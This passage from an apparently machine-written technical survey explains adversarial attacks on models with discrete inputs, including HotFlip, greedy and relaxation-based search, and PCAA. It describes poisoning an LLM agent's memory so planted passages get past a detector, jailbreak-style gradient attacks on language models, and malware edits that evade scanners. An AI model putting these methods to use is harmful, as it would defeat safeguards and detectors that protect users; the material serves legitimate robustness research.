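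The noise control mattered most for TabICL on the other dataset, where PGD beat noise by 35 points at a budget of 0.05 standard deviations but was almost equal to it at 0.5. The high success rate at 0.5 therefore mainly reflects sensitivity to any large change. Nassiri and colleagues let PGD alter every column and enforced no relationships between columns, so their results show that the models have weak points, but not that anyone could generate traffic with the altered values.

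Attackers can also change the context, which is closer to poisoning than to evasion. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Nassiri and colleagues put an unusual pattern of values into 10 of 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows harmless. On one dataset, TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of malicious rows with the same pattern as harmless, and TabICL did so for 99.7%. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context and favoured those closest to the opposite class.

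Models also differ in which changes to the context harm them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) replaced each value with its rank within the column. This hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 much more than an ordinary neural network trained on the same altered rows. It had almost no effect on Mitra, a foundation model that already converts its inputs to quantiles.

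## Searching directly over discrete edits

An attacker can search over edits to words, characters or the edges of a graph, much as the greedy and evolutionary attacks search over table rows. Every candidate is a genuine input as long as the edits are valid, but the number of candidates makes the search difficult.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose that an input has $n$ positions, such as the words of a sentence. Each position has $d$ options, including the original, and the attacker may change at most $k$ positions. The number of candidates is

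$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}(d-1)^j$$

because there are $\binom{n}{j}$ ways to choose $j$ positions and $d-1$ replacements for each. With 10 words, 5 options and 2 changes, this gives 1 + 40 + 720 = 761 candidates, and a computer can test them all. With 100 words, 16 options and 10 changes, there are about $10^{25}$. An attacker who writes a whole passage has even more choice. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, count about $10^{135}$ sequences of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500.

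Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that the problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the input, and probably none exists. They showed that an algorithm for the attack could also solve subset sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. Each number becomes a word that the attacker can keep or replace with a word worth zero, and the attacker tries to get the total as close as possible to the target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, the answer is to keep 3 and 8. The problem would be easy if the attacker could keep a fraction of each word, since 11/16 of every number also gives a total of 11.

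In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) argues that finding certain attacks on the memory of a language-model agent is NP-hard. The attacker may edit up to $r$ tokens of a stored passage, and must make its embedding similar enough to a victim's query for the agent to retrieve the passage, but not so similar that a detector flags it. Gowda assumes that the network computing the embedding is piecewise linear, as networks with ReLU units are. The argument uses the closest vector problem, which is to find the whole-number combination of given vectors nearest to a target. Each token contributes one vector, so choosing tokens means choosing coefficients.

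By contrast, an attacker who can move the embedding freely can solve the problem in polynomial time within one activation region. The same units are active for every input in such a region, so the network is linear there. The whole network can have exponentially many regions, so the continuous problem isn't necessarily easy overall. Gowda's proof has a gap, because the closest vector problem allows any whole number as a coefficient, while a token is either present or absent. Subset sum needs only these two choices, so the conclusion probably holds anyway.

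NP-hardness means that finding the best possible attack is hard in the worst case, but an attacker usually needs only one that works. In Gowda's own experiments, a simple greedy search replaced about four or five words per passage with synonyms. This got 80–100% of the malicious passages past the detector, and the agent retrieved them as often as before.

### HotFlip: the gradient step restricted to real words

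A gradient can still tell the attacker which edits to try. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, score every possible replacement at once. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, and let $e_v$ be the embedding of a candidate $v$. Replacing $x_i$ with $v$ changes the loss by about

$$\mathrm{score}(i, v) = (e_v - e_{x_i}) \cdot g_i$$

This is the first-order estimate $g \cdot \delta$ behind the continuous attacks. There, $\delta$ can be any vector within the budget, while here it has to be the difference between two embeddings in the vocabulary. Suppose that the current word is "good", with embedding $(1.0, 0.5)$, and the gradient is $(-2, 1)$:

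| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "good" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | $(0.8, 0.6)$ | $(-0.2, 0.1)$ | 0.5 |
| decent | $(0.2, 0.4)$ | $(-0.8, -0.1)$ | 1.5 |
| great | $(1.3, 0.4)$ | $(0.3, -0.1)$ | −0.7 |

HotFlip would choose "decent". An $\ell_2$ step would move in the direction $(-2, 1)$, where there may be no word. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the score using gradients with respect to the one-hot vectors, which gives the same number by the chain rule.

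One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every replacement at every position. Testing each replacement directly would take 19,000 forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 96. HotFlip treats inserting or deleting a character as a series of replacements, since the later characters of the word shift by one place.

HotFlip uses beam search to choose several edits. It keeps the $b$ most promising partly edited texts, recomputes their gradients, and extends each by one more edit. With a beam of ten and edits limited to 10% of the characters, it made a character-level news classifier assign a wrong label with at least 90% confidence to more than 90% of texts. For example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label of one story from world news to science. The edits rarely confused people, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

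The attack did far worse on a word-level classifier of film reviews. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar embedding to the original word and the same part of speech, and didn't allow changes to common function words. With one or two replacements, they fooled the model on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. This low rate isn't strong evidence that the model was robust, because the constraints left few replacements to try.

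### When the jump is too large

The linear estimate is accurate only for small changes, and a replacement word's embedding can be far from the original's. Suppose that moving a fraction $t$ of the way from "good" to "decent" changes the loss by $1.5t - 1.4t^2$. A tenth of the way there, the estimate is 0.15 and the true change is 0.136. At "decent", the estimate is 1.5 but the true change is 0.1, so "fine" may well be the better choice. Lei and colleagues add that ReLU units put kinks in the loss, and that even synonyms can have distant embeddings.

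Su and colleagues measured the error on a dense retriever, a search system that compares the embeddings of queries and passages. The replacement with the best gradient score was actually the best only 9% of the time, but the best replacement was among the top ten 58% of the time. *ADAPT* (2026) examined a similar gradient score for language-model prompts and found that many helpful replacements had mediocre scores and that the score favoured certain common tokens. *GlitchMiner* (2024) considers only tokens close to the current one, which makes the estimates more accurate but rules out larger jumps that might work better.

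A more common remedy is to use the gradient only to shortlist candidates. The attack in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) takes the 50 highest-scoring tokens at a position and runs the model on each. The attack's success also depends on how these tests are distributed across positions. A widely used version of HotFlip for retrievers picks a random position and tests, for example, 150 tokens there. Su and colleagues instead test the top five tokens at each of 30 positions and move on to the next five if none helps. Their method got a single planted passage into the top 20 results for 80.92% of test queries on one retriever and dataset, 15.24 percentage points more than HotFlip.

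### Greedy search and diminishing returns

A greedy search tests each possible edit, keeps the best one, and repeats until it has used its edit budget. It can miss pairs of edits that work only together. But if the attack's objective is submodular, meaning that an edit never helps more after other edits than before them, there is a limit to how far the result can fall short of the best set of edits within the budget.

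Suppose the best set of $k$ edits would raise the score by $G$. Because of diminishing returns, the separate gains from these edits at any point in the search add up to at least the gap between the current score and the best one. At least one of them therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the gap, and so does the edit that greedy search picks. After $k$ steps, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k G$, which is less than $G/e$. Greedy search thus achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible gain. For three edits, the bound is 70%.

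Lei and colleagues applied this classical result to text. They defined $f(S)$ as the highest score that an attacker can reach by changing only the positions in $S$, and set out to prove that $f$ is submodular for two simplified networks:

- A convolutional network without dropout or softmax, whose filters read windows of words that don't overlap. The output layer has no negative weights, and no permitted replacement lowers the response of any filter.
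- A recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights, and an activation function that never decreases and flattens out as its input grows.

These conditions are restrictive. For example, the recurrent classifier they attacked had 512 hidden units. The proof for the convolutional network also works only if each word has a single alternative. To see why, take three filters with output weights 2, 1 and 2, none of which responds to the original text. The first word can be replaced by A, which activates filters 1 and 2, or by B, which activates filter 3. Replacing the second word can activate filter 1, and replacing the third can activate filter 2.

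| Words the attacker may change | Best score | Best score if the third word may change too | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| First and second | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The gain from editing the third word is larger after another edit than before it, so returns don't diminish. The proof fails because it uses the largest difference between scores instead of the difference between the largest scores.

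Real networks also break the rule. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, a widely used language model, on a film review. Putting "get" into the review raised the probability of the label "negative" by 12%, but by 18% if "cinema" had already replaced another word. The probabilities were only about 0.00003. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) reports a larger violation, where one edit added 0.0024 to the score on its own and 0.0281 after other edits, and also shows that an extra edit can lower the score.

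Being able to undo edits helps when they interact. At every step, the local search of Liu and colleagues considers replacing another word, restoring an original word, or exchanging one replacement for another. In tests on 26 models, it consistently succeeded more often than greedy search. It usually needed about a tenth as many queries as evolutionary and similar population-based searches, with at least the same success rate. Liu and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't require the score to have diminishing returns, but the bound weakens as the score departs further from that property.

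Another approach is to test each new edit with every subset of the earlier ones. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) describes a greedy attack of this kind that works on any categorical data but requires too much computation to be practical for large inputs. After ten edits, each new candidate must be tested with 1,024 subsets.

### Gradients and search together

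If the linear estimate were exact, the scores of different positions would add up, so the attacker could solve the problem by taking the best replacement at each position and keeping the $k$ with the highest scores. Lei and colleagues compared an attack based on this estimate with a greedy search that tests replacements on the model. They also tried a hybrid that uses the gradient to pick five promising positions and then tests combinations of replacements there. The table shows success rates, in percent, against a convolutional network when the attacker could replace up to 20% of the words.

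| Data | Gradient only | Greedy search | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 12.8 | 28.4 | 45.4 |
| Emails | 3.4 | 24.9 | 45.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1 | 45.0 | 55.9 |

The combination took about a quarter as long as greedy search. Part of its advantage comes from an unusual test setup in which the network kept 5% dropout on, so its output varied randomly. Lei and colleagues note that the gain from a single word was hard to distinguish from this noise. The weak results of the gradient-only attack are less surprising, since it relies on the linear estimate for many large jumps at once.

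*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses no gradients. It first masks each word or character to find the ones that matter most, then tests replacements only at those positions. For a 326-word review, with five changes and 500 possible replacements for each, this takes about 2,800 runs of the model. Changing five characters reduced the accuracy of character-level convolutional networks to that of guessing. The paper's other attack, which uses a relaxation, needs fewer runs but succeeds less often.

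### One search for any type of input

These attacks differ mainly in which edits they allow and how they choose between them, so software can handle these two parts separately. Liu and colleagues describe TextAttack as a toolbox for combining new and existing components. It divides an attack into a transformation that proposes edits, constraints that reject some of them, and a search method that picks from the rest. In the character-level version of HotFlip, for example, the transformation changes a character, the constraint rejects edits that produce another word in the vocabulary, and the search method is beam search.

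URET, a toolkit by Eykholt and colleagues, extends this idea beyond text. It treats every possible input as a point in a graph and every permitted edit as a link to another point. An attack is a path from the original input to one that the model gets wrong. The user defines the edits and any rules that relate parts of the input to each other. URET can search by testing every edit, consulting a table of edits that worked before, or using a model trained to predict good ones.

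This makes search as general a framework as PGD. It needs a list of valid edits and a way to score the results, where PGD needs a gradient and a projection. On mortgage applications, URET fooled a random forest every time, with an average of 1.04 edits, and a boosted tree model 58% of the time. But whether the edits are valid depends on the user's list, which in this test included changes to the applicant's age group, gender and race.

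Eykholt and colleagues also edited malware files in ways meant to keep them working, such as renaming sections. With up to three edits, 38 of 93 files got past the classifier. The scanners on VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products, detected these files at an average rate of 58%, compared with 82% for the original malware. Some of those scanners look for known byte patterns instead of using a learned model, so the drop doesn't measure only transfer between learned models.

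### Attacking features instead of objects

A separate test shows what can go wrong when an attacker uses gradients to change features and only then looks for a matching object. Some malware generates large numbers of domain names to find the server that controls it, and the test used a classifier for detecting these names from 20 numerical features. URET could make up to three edits to the letters and digits of a name. It either searched for edits that raised the classifier's loss, or first ran PGD on the features and then searched for a name whose features changed in the same direction.

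| Search method | Loss: success | Loss: seconds per name | PGD target: success | PGD target: seconds per name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every edit | 85% | 0.36 | 56% | 22.8 |
| Table of past results | 45% | 0.28 | 50% | 12.4 |
| Trained model | 70% | 0.40 | 43% | 0.6 |
| Random edits | 23% | 0.09 | 27% | 0.09 |

The most thorough search was less successful and about 60 times slower when it used targets from PGD. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that some of these targets were combinations of features that no domain name has.

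The same mismatch affects defences. Training the classifier on feature vectors altered by PGD raised its accuracy on edited domain names only from 19% to 29%, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered names from 92% to 82%. Training on edited names instead raised accuracy on edited names to 45% and left accuracy on unaltered names at 92%. The training edits probably resembled the test edits, which would favour this defence, but the classifier still misclassified more than half of the edited names.

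Ebrahimi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their news classifier. Training on perturbed character embeddings lowered HotFlip's success rate from 98.16% to 87.43%, while training on HotFlip's own character changes lowered it to 69.32%. In both experiments, training on inputs an attacker could submit helped the model more than training on perturbed numbers that might not correspond to any input.

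## Relaxing discrete choices into continuous variables

An attacker can search for an adversarial example directly among the valid discrete inputs. Alternatively, the attacker can extend the set of inputs to a continuous one, follow the gradient there, and round the result to a valid input. The same mathematics applies to words, categories in a table and edges in a graph.

Suppose an input has $n$ positions with $d$ options each. A real input gives every position a one-hot vector, which is a corner of the simplex. The relaxation allows any point of the simplex, so position $i$ gets non-negative weights $p_{iv}$ that sum to 1. A position with the options "good", "fine" and "decent" might have weights $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. A yes-no choice, such as whether an edge exists, needs only one number $s$ between 0 and 1, because the other option has weight $1-s$. The set of all allowed weights is the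 convex hull of the real inputs. The same relaxation is common in other fields. For example, *Congruence Decomposition with Neural Block Solvers for Large-Scale PCI Assignment* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to assign identity codes to the cells of a mobile phone network so that they interfere less with each other.

### Averaging the input or averaging the loss

A real input has a loss, but a fractional one needs a definition. The averaged-input relaxation feeds the model the weighted average of the embeddings at each position:

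$$\bar e_i = \sum_v p_{iv}\, e_v, \qquad \text{maximise } L(f(\bar e_1, \dots, \bar e_n), y)$$

The expected-loss relaxation treats the weights as probabilities. It draws one option for each position independently, so the model only receives real inputs, and maximises the average loss:

$$F(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\, L(f(x'), y) = \sum_{x'} L(f(x'), y) \prod_i p_{i,x'_i}$$

A single token shows the difference between the loss of an averaged input and the expected loss. Suppose the token has two options, with embeddings $-1$ and $+1$, and the loss at embedding $e$ is $1 - e^2$. Both real inputs have a loss of 0. With weight $p$ on $+1$, the average embedding is $2p - 1$ and its loss is $4p(1-p)$, which peaks at 1 when $p = 0.5$. The expected loss is 0 for every $p$ because it averages two zeros. The relaxation gap, the highest relaxed loss minus the highest loss on real inputs, is 1 for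 the averaged input and 0 for the expected loss.

The gap for averaged inputs depends on how the loss curves. If the loss were convex in the embeddings, its value at an average would be at most the average of the individual losses, and therefore at most the largest of them. Mixing options would then not help the attacker. The loss $1-e^2$ is concave, so mixing does help. A neural network's loss is usually neither convex nor concave, and the gap varies with the model and the input.

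The same problem occurs when embeddings are optimised directly. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a single embedding that keeps a language model generating text until it reaches its output limit. Replacing the embedding with real tokens consistently removed the effect, because the tokens' embeddings were too far from the optimised one.

The expected loss avoids this problem but takes more computation. Computing it exactly requires running the model on each of the $d^n$ real inputs, rather than once on an averaged input, so in practice the attacker has to estimate it from samples. The two relaxations agree when the loss is linear in each position's weights. This holds for the objective used by Qiu and colleagues, which sums the interference between pairs of cells that share a label.

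### Why the expected loss has no gap without a budget

Suppose that the attacker may change every position. Fix the weights everywhere except at position $i$, and let $c_v$ be the expected loss when that position takes option $v$. The draws are independent, so $c_v$ doesn't depend on the weights at position $i$, and

$$F(p) = \sum_v p_{iv}\, c_v \le \max_v c_v$$

The expected loss is thus linear in the weights at position $i$, so moving all the weight at that position to the option with the largest $c_v$ can't lower the loss. Doing the same at each position in turn leads to a corner, which is a real input whose loss is at least as high as the initial expected loss. The highest expected loss therefore equals the highest loss on real inputs, and the gap is zero.

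The proof is also a rounding method, which Qiu and colleagues call conditional expectation rounding. Suppose that an attacker can make either, both or neither of two edits, with these losses:

| | Without edit 2 | With edit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without edit 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| With edit 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

At weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ the expected loss is 0.325. Making edit 1 raises it to 0.35, while leaving edit 1 out lowers it to 0.30, so the method makes edit 1. It then leaves out edit 2, because that gives a loss of 0.4 and making the edit gives 0.3. The final loss of 0.4 is higher than 0.325, as proved, but lower than the highest possible loss, 0.6.

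A zero gap between the relaxed and discrete maxima doesn't make the attack easy. Gradient ascent can also get stuck with edit 1 alone, because adding edit 2 or removing edit 1 lowers the loss. *Submodular Function Maximization via the Multilinear Relaxation and Contention Resolution Schemes* (2011) notes that functions of this type are in general neither concave nor convex. Maximising them is hard in general, because the discrete problem with the same maximum is NP-hard.

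### How a budget brings the gap back

The proof no longer works under an edit budget, because the attacker can't choose each position freely. Suppose that the budget allows one edit but the model is fooled only when two edits are made together, so the loss is $s_1 s_2$. The natural relaxation treats $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the probabilities of making each edit and requires $s_1 + s_2 \le 1$, which limits only the average number of edits. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, independent draws make both edits a quarter of the time, so the expected loss is 0.25, even though every real input within the budget has a loss of 0.

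The gap can be larger with more edits. If an attack needs ten edits and the budget allows nine, a weight of 0.9 on each edit gives an expected loss of $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35.

Submodular losses, where edits have diminishing returns, avoid the gap. Suppose that the attacker raises $s_i$ by $t$ and lowers $s_j$ by $t$, which leaves the total unchanged. Because $F$ is linear in each weight separately,

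$$\frac{d^2F}{dt^2} = -2\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial s_i\, \partial s_j}$$

The derivative on the right measures how much making one edit changes the average gain from the other. With diminishing returns it is never positive, so $F$ is convex in $t$ and reaches its maximum at an end of the permitted range, where at least one of the two weights is 0 or 1. Repeating the exchange leaves at most one fractional weight. $F$ is linear in that weight, and a whole-number budget allows rounding it up or down. Dughmi (2009), in *Submodular Functions*, proves the result for a wider class of constraints and calls the procedure pipage rounding.

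For example, if either of the two edits is enough to fool the model, the loss is $s_1 + s_2 - s_1 s_2$. This loss is 0.75 at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and rises to 1 as all the weight moves to one edit. If the loss is instead $s_1 s_2$, moving weight $t$ from one edit to the other gives $0.25 - t^2$, which falls to 0 when one edit has all the weight.

*A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization* (2026) describes a random version of pipage rounding that chooses between the two ends so that every weight stays the same on average. It never evaluates the loss, and its result always stays within the budget. For a submodular loss, the expected value is also at least as high as before rounding. Networks often violate diminishing returns, as the tests on film reviews showed, so an attacker can rely on the budget guarantee but not the one about the loss.

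Another way to remove the gap is to apply the budget to each draw instead of the average. The attacker subtracts a penalty $\beta$ from the loss of every real input that exceeds the budget. The expected penalised loss is still linear in each position's weights, so a corner is optimal, and a large enough $\beta$ keeps that corner within the budget. In the example with loss $s_1 s_2$, the objective becomes $(1-\beta)s_1 s_2$, which is never positive once $\beta$ is at least 1. *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) constructs differentiable objectives of this kind for several constraints, including a limit on the number of chosen items.

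### Staying on the simplex

A gradient step usually takes the weights off the simplex. *Projection onto the probability simplex* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang, 2013) gives a short proof that a known algorithm finds the nearest point on the simplex. The algorithm adds the same number $\lambda$ to every weight, replaces negative results with 0, and chooses $\lambda$ so that the total is 1.

Suppose a step moves the weights from $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ to $(0.9, 0.4, -0.1)$. To find $\lambda$, the algorithm sorts the weights and tests how many can stay positive. If all three did, $\lambda$ would be $(1 - 1.2)/3$, or about $-0.07$, and the smallest weight would be negative. If only the largest two stay positive, $\lambda$ is $(1 - 1.3)/2 = -0.15$, and the projection is $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$. Sorting takes most of the time, about $d \log d$ operations for $d$ options. If the weights must sum to another number,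 such as a budget, that number replaces the 1.

The zeros are useful because they remove options. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) applied this projection to token weights. In one run, the projection cut the number of possible tokens at each position from about 65,000 to about 10.

Exponentiated gradient descent needs no projection because it multiplies each weight by the exponential of its step and then divides the results by their sum. With the same step of $(0.3, 0.1, -0.2)$, the new weights are $(0.66, 0.27, 0.07)$. A weight can become tiny but never zero. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) uses this update to generate text.

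*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) argues that Euclidean projection is poorly suited to probabilities because straight-line distance is a poor measure of how much two distributions differ. It recommends mirror descent, the family of methods that includes the exponentiated update. But an attacker uses the weights only to find a real input, so this objection matters less than whether the rounded result fools the model.

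### Gumbel-softmax

The expected loss poses a different problem, since a random draw of a real option has no useful gradient with respect to the weights. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace the draw with a smooth approximation. It starts from an exact way of drawing option $v$ with probability $p_v$: for each option, draw $u_v$ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute the Gumbel noise $G_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v)$, and pick the option with the largest $\ln p_v + G_v$. Gumbel-softmax turns these sums into weights instead of picking the largest:

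$$y_v = \frac{\exp\left((\ln p_v + G_v)/\tau\right)}{\sum_w \exp\left((\ln p_w + G_w)/\tau\right)}$$

The randomness is now in $G$, which doesn't depend on $p$, so backpropagation can compute the gradient through $y$. The temperature $\tau$ determines how close $y$ is to a one-hot vector. For probabilities $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and noise $(0.1, 2.0, -0.4)$, the exact draw picks the second option, and the soft versions are:

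| Temperature | Weights |
|---|---|
| 10 | $(0.351, 0.374, 0.275)$ |
| 1 | $(0.334, 0.637, 0.029)$ |
| 0.1 | $(0.002, 0.998, 0.000)$ |

Lowering the temperature brings the inputs at which the gradient is computed closer to real ones, but makes the gradient vary more between draws. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero, although a fixed temperature of 1 worked for one of their tasks. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers the temperature along a cosine curve.

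Gumbel-softmax brings back part of the gap because the model receives mixtures again. In the example with embeddings $-1$ and $+1$, suppose each option has probability 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the soft weight on $+1$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the average loss is $2/3$, while both real inputs have a loss of 0. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces the average loss to about 0.1.

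The straight-through estimator also works here, using the exact one-hot draw in the forward pass and the soft weights in the backward pass. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) combines it with a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.5. Jang and colleagues trained networks with discrete units on MNIST and found that soft samples did better than the straight-through estimator. On a generative model with categorical units, the test loss was 101.5 with soft samples and 107.8 with straight-through.

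A third estimator, the score function, multiplies the loss of each discrete sample by the gradient of the sample's log-probability. It is correct on average and works on black-box models, but it is very noisy. The same generative model trained with it had a test loss of 110.6.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2019) used Gumbel-softmax to find sentences that made translation models produce outputs up to 50 times longer than the input. Their attack starts by giving each original token a score of 1 and every other token a score of $-1$, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the original token would start with a probability of only 0.07%. The scores can take any value, so the update needs no projection. The update also doesn't limit how many tokens change.

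The relaxation attack of Yang and colleagues uses Gumbel-softmax to train two networks, one that picks the positions to change and one that picks the replacements. Once trained, the networks can attack new texts without further optimisation.

### Entropy penalties

Averaged inputs can have a high loss because of the mixing itself, so an attacker may want to penalise mixtures. The entropy of a position's weights, $H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, is 0 at a corner and largest when all the weights are equal. The attacker then maximises the loss minus $\beta H(p)$.

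In the one-token example, the even mixture has a loss of 1 and an entropy of 0.69. It remains better than both real inputs until $\beta$ reaches 1.44. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as a weight leaves zero, so with any positive $\beta$, an attack that starts at a corner can't leave it by small steps. This is a reason to start with $\beta$ at zero and increase it gradually.

Geisler and colleagues use a constraint instead of a penalty. They measure the spread by the Gini index, $1 - \sum_v p_v^2$, and push the weights away from an even mixture when the index exceeds a limit, which they tighten gradually at first. This helped only slightly, reducing the average loss, which their attack minimises, from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01. Limiting the spread is still necessary with Gumbel-softmax, because a low temperature makes each sample nearly one-hot but can leave the underlying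 probabilities spread out.

The sign of an entropy term is easy to get wrong. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) defines its objective as the attack loss minus $\tau H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the weights and $\tau$ is a positive constant. Minimising this favours spread-out weights, so any pressure towards single tokens has to come from another term, which measures how far the weights are from their rounded version.

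### Rounding

The simplest rounding rule, argmax, gives each position its most heavily weighted option and ignores how the positions interact. In the example with two edits, weights of $(0.6, 0.6)$ have an expected loss of 0.348, but argmax makes both edits, which gives a loss of 0.3. Conditional expectation rounding makes only edit 2, which gives a loss of 0.6.

If the budget allows $K$ changes, the attacker can keep the $K$ with the largest weights. *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (2026) uses this rule to choose a vocabulary of limited size, and compares it with a stricter rule that keeps only items whose weight is almost 1 and usually leaves part of the budget unused.

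Sampling is often more effective, because the attacker can draw many real inputs and keep the best. If 2% of draws fool the model, 100 draws have an 87% chance of including at least one success. Each draw requires running the model, so sampling is a form of search, which the relaxation makes more efficient.

Rounding does little harm when the relaxed solution is already close to a real input. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) makes this precise for attacks that choose whole-number weights. In terms of a loss to be maximised, its bound for a relaxed point $w$ and its rounded version $\hat w$ is

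$$L(w) - L(\hat w) \le \nabla L(w) \cdot (w - \hat w) + \frac{\xi}{2}\lVert w - \hat w \rVert_2^2$$

where $\xi$ limits how fast the gradient can change. In the one-token example, measured in the embedding, the gradient is 0 at the midpoint, $\xi$ is 2 and the distance is 1. The bound is therefore 1, which is exactly the loss that rounding destroys.

A large drop in loss from rounding doesn't prove that a better real input exists. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) distinguishes between errors caused by incomplete optimisation, relaxation and rounding. For an attack, the shortfall from the best real input equals the loss the optimiser missed, plus the loss removed by rounding, minus the relaxation gap. In the one-token example, these are 0, 1 and 1, so the shortfall is 0 and no rounding rule could have done better.

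However large the gap is, an attacker can test the rounded input on the model. Geisler and colleagues do this after every gradient step and keep the best discrete input found so far.

### PCAA: optimising a distribution over categories

Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, apply the expected-loss relaxation to any categorical input. Their attack, PCAA, gives each position $i$ a distribution $\pi_i$ over its permitted categories. For a budget of $k$ changes, it aims to solve

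$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi}\, L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{x' \sim \pi}\left(\lVert x' - x \rVert_0 > k\right) \le \delta$$

(The paper writes $\ge k$, which would also count inputs that use the budget exactly.) This constraint applies to the draws, not just their average. Draws over the budget contribute at most $\delta$ times the highest possible loss, so the relaxation gap can't exceed that amount.

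The probability in the constraint is hard to differentiate, so PCAA replaces it with a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi}\, L(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max\left(\sum_i -\ln \pi_i(x_i) - \zeta,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\pi_i(x_i)$ is the probability that position $i$ keeps its original category. Xu and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent, but only one implies the other. A position whose term in the sum is $c_i$ changes with probability $1 - \exp(-c_i)$, which is also the probability that a Poisson variable with mean $c_i$ is at least 1. If the sum is at most $\zeta$, the number of changes is therefore no more likely to exceed $k$ than a Poisson variable with mean $\zeta$ is. With $\zeta = 2$, the probability of more than five changes is at most 1.7%.

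The reverse doesn't hold. Five changes with a probability of 0.99 each never exceed a budget of five, yet their sum is 23. A certain change has an infinite penalty, although the best solution without the penalty is a corner. PCAA therefore depends on trying several values of $\zeta$ and on sampling at the end. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Give every position an initial distribution, stored as positive numbers that need not sum to 1.
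2. Draw several inputs with Gumbel-softmax, run the model on them and average the gradients of the loss.
3. Take a gradient step on the loss minus the penalty, and clip the numbers to a fixed range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. Draw 100 real inputs from the result. The attack succeeds if any of them is within the budget and fools the model.

Xu and colleagues compared PCAA with four searches. Combination search tries every replacement at every position, picks the $k$ positions where a single change matters most, and tests all combinations of replacements there. Greedy search picks the same positions but chooses the replacements one position at a time. The other two are gradient-guided versions of these searches, which choose the positions from one gradient computation. With 70 options per position and four changes, there are about 24 million combinations, whereas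 the number of model runs in PCAA doesn't depend on the number of options or changes allowed.

The data were system records for intrusion prevention, with 20 features and 1,103 categories; news articles, with 70 possible replacements per character; and gene fragments, with 60 positions and five categories. The table gives the success rate in percent, with the average time in seconds in brackets. A dash means the attack took over ten hours.

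| Data | Attack | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Combination | 66.1 (38.5) | 81.2 (2,028) | – | – |
| | Greedy | 66.1 (35.4) | 71.3 (38.1) | 79.4 (39.9) | 91.2 (43.2) |
| | Gradient, combination | 41.5 (2.1) | 75.5 (1,022) | – | – |
| | Gradient, greedy | 41.5 (2.1) | 63.7 (2.0) | 70.8 (2.9) | 82.4 (4.6) |
| | PCAA | 67.6 (14.0) | 80.5 (13.8) | 88.4 (13.0) | 96.6 (14.6) |
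| News | Combination | 41.2 (15.3) | 67.4 (21.9) | 75.9 (356) | – |
| | Greedy | 41.2 (15.3) | 60.7 (15.4) | 66.3 (15.5) | 86.6 (15.9) |
| | Gradient, combination | 32.4 (0.4) | 59.2 (3.2) | 67.8 (151) | – |
| | Gradient, greedy | 32.4 (0.4) | 41.3 (0.4) | 56.1 (0.5) | 72.3 (0.9) |
| | PCAA | 46.3 (16.0) | 67.3 (15.8) | 76.7 (19.2) | 90.2 (17.4) |
| Genes | Combination | 72.1 (0.9) | 79.0 (1.0) | 86.6 (1.4) | 92.6 (8.3) |
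| | Greedy | 72.1 (0.9) | 74.4 (0.9) | 78.2 (0.9) | 83.7 (0.9) |
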